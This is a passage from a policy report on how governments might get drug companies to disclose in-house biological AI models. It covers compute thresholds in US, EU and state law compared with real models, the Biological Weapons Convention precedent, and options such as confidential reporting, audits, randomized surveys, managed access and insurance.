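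The duty depended on training a model, so a company could not have avoided it by keeping the model in-house. But it was unclear which biological models counted. The order targeted "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as having at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses. OpenDDE, the open model that approached Isomorphic's results on antibodies, has 655 million parameters. A company could also have argued that a model trained on protein structures had not learned mainly from sequences.

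In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a detailed reporting rule (Federal Register, 2024), but the rule left biological models to "a separate survey". President Trump revoked the executive order behind the rule in January 2025, before the department finalized it.

The European Union's AI Act sets a higher threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce risks, including biological ones. The European Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose only if it can generate language, or images or video from text, so a large DNA model would not normally qualify. The Act also exempts models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research and development, and most research on models that are not yet on the market. The European drug industry's trade association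 has argued that the research exemption covers AI used in drug research. A company that sells access to its model would have a weaker claim to the exemption than one that uses its model only to choose molecules.

Even where the EU AI Act applies, developers' reports are uneven. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and document biological risks. They use different methods, baselines and formats, so regulators struggle to compare results across companies. Any reporting scheme for in-house models would have the same problem unless it included a standard form.

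California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a broad, adaptable model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets similar thresholds. Eli Lilly and Pfizer have revenues many times the threshold, but their biological models were almost certainly trained with too little compute to be covered.

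One provision of the Californian law would suit in-house models well. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models. The law keeps these summaries confidential by exempting them from public records requests. The requirement already covers models that outsiders cannot use, but it applies only to the largest AI companies.

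### How the thresholds compare with real models

*Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025), a paper from a consortium of engineering biologists, gives training figures for AlphaFold 3 and RFdiffusion. The figure for Evo 2, about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, comes from a standard rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per DNA letter, applied to 40 billion parameters and nine trillion letters. The figure for the five drug companies' version of OpenFold3 assumes that their 80 chips could each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and ran at 40% of that capacity for a month. It leaves out the earlier training of OpenFold3 itself.

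| Model | Training operations | 2023 US order, 10²³ | EU AI Act, 10²⁵ | California and New York, 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFdiffusion | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | About 470 times too small | About 47,000 times too small | About 470,000 times too small |
| AlphaFold 2 | 3 × 10²¹ | About 33 times too small | About 3,300 times too small | About 33,000 times too small |
| OpenFold3, further trained by five drug companies | About 8 × 10²² | Just below | About 120 times too small | About 1,200 times too small |
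| AlphaFold 3 | 1.4 × 10²³ | Just above | About 70 times too small | About 700 times too small |
| Evo 2 | About 2.2 × 10²⁴ | About 22 times the threshold | About 5 times too small | About 46 times too small |

No model in the table reaches the thresholds now in force. At the speed assumed in the earlier calculation, Lilly's whole cluster would need about a month to reach the European threshold and more than ten months to reach the American states' threshold. It would have passed the revoked biological threshold in about eight hours.

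The 2023 order also required reports on any computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. Lilly's cluster, one of the drug industry's largest computers, can perform about 9 × 10¹⁸, less than a tenth of that, so this rule would not have required a report on it either.

Lower thresholds would not solve the problem, because a model's size is a poor guide to its danger. Rivera points out that the 2023 order would have covered AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins, but missed RFdiffusion, which can design entirely new ones and may therefore create greater hazards. Size is also a poor guide to quality. Of 72 models with results on a public test of predicting the effects of mutations, the tenth best was a small one with a handful of simple parameters.

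Rivera would replace compute thresholds with capability thresholds, under which a company would have to report a model that could do certain dangerous things. Capability is a more direct measure of danger than compute, but measuring it requires agreed tests, and biology has few. A company that had never tested its model also would not know that it had to report it. A trigger based on training data would be cruder but easier to apply. For example, a government could require a report on any model trained on unpublished measurements of how pathogens behave, whatever its size.

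### The American framework and the drug regulators

In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary framework for advanced AI models. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government must offer protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, and the order rules out any mandatory licence.

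The order does not mention biology. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, based on a classified test of their skill at cyber operations. A protein design model has no such skill, so the order would not cover it even if it could design dangerous proteins. A general chatbot could qualify because of its hacking ability, and officials might then examine its biological capabilities too. The 30-day period also ends at a model's release, so it does not apply to a model that is only used in-house. The framework may differ from the order in ways outsiders cannot see, since the White House finalised it in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

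Companies already send drug regulators confidential files on every medicine, which would seem to make these regulators better placed to obtain disclosure. They ask about AI, however, to judge whether a medicine is safe and effective. In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration asks companies to show that a model is credible when its output supports a regulatory decision, and the guidance explicitly excludes drug discovery. The European Medicines Agency's 2024 paper on AI treats discovery as low-risk for the agency's purposes, because a bad prediction at that stage mostly costs the company money. Neither agency asks whether a model used to discover drugs could also propose toxic compounds.

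An in-house biological model can therefore fall outside all of these rules. Several apply to the general models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the companies that already publish the most about biological risk also have the most extensive legal duties to report it.

### The precedent of the Biological Weapons Convention

The drug industry has faced a demand for openness before. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans countries from developing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it provided for no inspectors. The Soviet programme hidden behind Biopreparat showed how easily a country could break the ban. From 1995, member countries negotiated in Geneva over a protocol that would let them check one another's compliance.

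Under the 2001 draft, each country would have declared its most relevant laboratories and factories. A small international staff would have visited some of them at random, and a country that suspected a violation could have asked for an investigation. PhRMA, the American drug industry's trade association, objected to the routine visits. Its members feared that an experienced visitor could learn a lot from the layout of a plant or the settings on a machine, and some visitors would come from countries with competing companies.

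Supporters replied that the draft left the host in control of what visitors saw during routine visits. Britain and several other countries had also held trial visits, which suggested that a company could protect its secrets and still answer the important questions. The US government rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that inspections would probably not catch a determined cheat and would put biodefence work and confidential business information at risk. The negotiations collapsed, and the convention still has no inspection system.

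Countries disagreed about export controls as well as commercial secrecy, and the US government had its own biodefence secrets to protect. The industry's objections gave it a respectable argument for rejecting the draft, but it might well have done so even without them.

Companies do not always resist inspection. Chemical manufacturers helped shape the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, and its inspectors have since made thousands of visits to commercial plants. Chemical weapons are easier to inspect for than biological ones, partly because a militarily useful stock usually requires large amounts of particular ingredients, which inspectors can count, whereas a small vial of bacteria can grow into a large batch. An AI model is even harder to inspect, because an employee can copy it to a portable drive and delete the original before inspectors arrive.

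A scheme that sent foreign inspectors to look for models would therefore probably fare worse than the 2001 draft. Reporting to a company's own government avoids the objection about foreign competitors, and drug companies already give their governments manufacturing details they would never show a rival.

### The industry's objections and the replies

A drug company asked to report its models could object that nearly all of them are harmless. According to Rivera, many developers think the risks are minimal and poorly defined. At a workshop in January 2025, several protein designers argued that a design on a computer is not a hazard until somebody makes it, and that most designs fail once made. On this view, governments should concentrate on the companies that make DNA to order.

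Rivera agrees that DNA orders need better checks but replies that it is safer to spot a threat while it is still a design. As models improve, a person will also need to make and test fewer candidates to find one that works. This answers the argument that design is harmless, but it does not show that the government needs a file on a model for improving heart drugs. A reporting rule would be easier to defend if it required almost no information about such models.

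Companies could also argue that leaks are inevitable, because a government office that held descriptions of every company's models would attract spies. In its 2024 proposal, the Commerce Department called the information it wanted "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it. The best reply is to collect less. A stolen file that listed only model types and broad data classes would embarrass a company, but it would not let a competitor rebuild the company's models.

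The most troubling objection is that a duty to report bad results discourages testing. A cautious lawyer will advise a company not to test if finding a dangerous ability means filling in forms and answering officials' questions, while a company that never tests can simply write "not tested". Officials could counter this by testing untested models themselves, starting with those trained on pathogen data, and by promising not to punish a company for what it finds and reports promptly.

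Critics of the industry add that other parts of biology already accept oversight. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites researchers from six universities who wrote that developers often release biological models without basic safety assessments, a practice other life scientists would not tolerate. It also reports growing calls for government review to replace voluntary consultation. Most of this criticism concerns released models, so it supports testing before release more directly than it supports reports on models that stay inside a company.

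### Confidential reports to government

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal is the most detailed scheme. Each quarter, a company would have had to notify the department of any training above the threshold and any it planned for the next six months. The department would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company that stopped such training would still have had to confirm this for seven more quarters, so officials would have noticed if it stopped reporting.

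The proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government collect information from industry for national defence. The Act bars officials from publishing what companies report unless the President decides that secrecy would harm national defence. A company that reported would gain legal protection for its secrets, and perhaps a chance to give its views before officials wrote stricter rules. These rewards are small, so few companies would be likely to report unless they had to.

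The department expected the scheme to cover no more than 15 companies and to take them about 5,000 hours a year in total, or roughly 330 hours each if all 15 had to report. A biological version would cover many more companies but could require much less work from each.

Officials could catch a false report by using the Act's powers to inspect records and premises and take sworn testimony, but it would be harder to notice that a company had never reported at all. In *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, asked for a confidential channel for workers and a registry of large collections of chips (Chaudhry, 2024). The registry would help little in biology, because the five drug companies got their results with only 16 chips each. The channel for workers is more promising, because training and using a model involves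 engineers, chemists and managers, any of whom might know that the company had not reported it.

A report is useful only if somebody acts on it, so the scheme would also need something like the "if-then" rules that Berke and colleagues propose.

### Outside audits and surveys that publish only totals

The Belfer Center report proposes a market of private auditors licensed by the government. Officials would define the safety outcomes, government standards bodies would supply the technical standards, and the auditors would check that companies met them. The proposal covers the most advanced general AI models, but a government could extend it to biological ones.

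An audit would appeal to a drug company because the company would keep its model and data. The auditor could run tests on the company's own computers and give the government only the results. A good audit might also reassure partners. An auditor who could see training records and user logs would have a fair chance of catching a false claim about data or access. But auditors can test only the models they know about, and a company that wanted to hide one would not mention it. Auditors who depend on companies for their fees may also hesitate to look hard, so the government would have to re-check some of their work.

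A less intrusive option is a confidential survey with only totals published, such as the number of companies with a model trained on pathogen data. No prominent organisation seems to have worked out such a scheme for biological models, although the Commerce Department has long surveyed sensitive industries in confidence. Companies would learn about the industry as a whole without publicly revealing what they have. The agency running the survey would have to withhold very small totals, because a total of one would point to a single company.

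Statisticians have a method for asking questions that companies would be afraid to answer honestly. Suppose an agency asks 500 companies whether any of their models has shown a dangerous ability. Each company secretly flips a coin, then answers yes if it lands heads and tells the truth if it lands tails. If 300 companies answer yes, about 250 of them did so because their coin landed heads. The other 50 came from the 250 or so companies that answered truthfully, so about 20% of all the companies, or 100, have such a model. Nobody can tell which ones, because any company that answered yes might have done so only because of the coin.

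The method makes the estimate less precise, and the true number in this example could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to 145. It also makes individual lies impossible to detect, though it is meant to remove the motive for lying. It would suit a government that wanted to know how large the problem was before deciding whether to require named reports.

### Managed access with shared records

Under the managed access that Carter and Butchello propose, the developer's server can record who asks for what, flag unusual requests and refuse some of them. Even counting each person's queries can reveal odd behaviour. A few participants in their project suggested informing the police in serious cases.

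The developer keeps control of its weights and can still earn money from the model. Funders or a national laboratory might help pay for hosting. If several developers shared their records of refused requests, a person turned away by one company could not simply try the next. Carter and Butchello do not propose this, and privacy law and competition between companies would make it difficult. One of their interviewees also warned that some scientists might not want to identify themselves, for fear of losing funding over their research interests.

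Rivera opposes managed access for current models because academic groups could not afford it, it prevents users from retraining a model for their own purposes, and nobody has clearly defined the threats it is supposed to stop. A large drug company could easily afford it, but an in-house model has no outside users to vet, so managed access would reveal few of the models that companies now keep private. It could still improve security inside a company, because logs of employees' requests would help catch insider misuse. An auditor could also check the logs and treat any gap as a warning sign.

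### Self-assessment, funders and insurers

RAND's planned calculator and Carter and Butchello's guidance would both help developers assess their own models. A company can do this while disclosing almost nothing, and it may discover an ability that nobody there had thought about. According to Carter and Butchello, well-resourced developers have already assessed their tools, but each in its own way. A common method would make the results easier to compare if companies later had to report them.

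Nobody outside a company would know whether it had carried out a self-assessment, answered honestly or ignored the result. Self-assessment can therefore help companies prepare for disclosure but cannot replace it.

Carter and Butchello recommend that funders offer cheap computing to developers who manage access properly. Funders could also require a confidential report on every model they pay for. A grant officer who knew the project would notice a missing report, and the funder could withhold the next payment. This would work well for universities and for start-ups that depend on grants, but it would have little effect on Lilly or Pfizer, which can pay for their own models.

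Insurers might have more influence over large companies. NTI's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology* explains that insurers can encourage precautions through their prices and conditions. An insurer could ask which biological models a company runs and who can use them, and offer a lower premium if the answers are good. The insurer already must keep its clients' information confidential. A company that hid a model would also risk losing its cover, because insurers can often refuse a claim if the client concealed something important.

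The insurer might discover the lie only after an accident. It would also need some idea of how likely an accident is and who would have to pay for it. NTI points out that one company may supply the model, another make the biological material and a third run the experiment, and that an infection can spread to countries where none of them operates. Until courts or lawmakers settle who is liable in such a case, insurers have little basis for setting a price, and drug companies have little reason to answer their questions.
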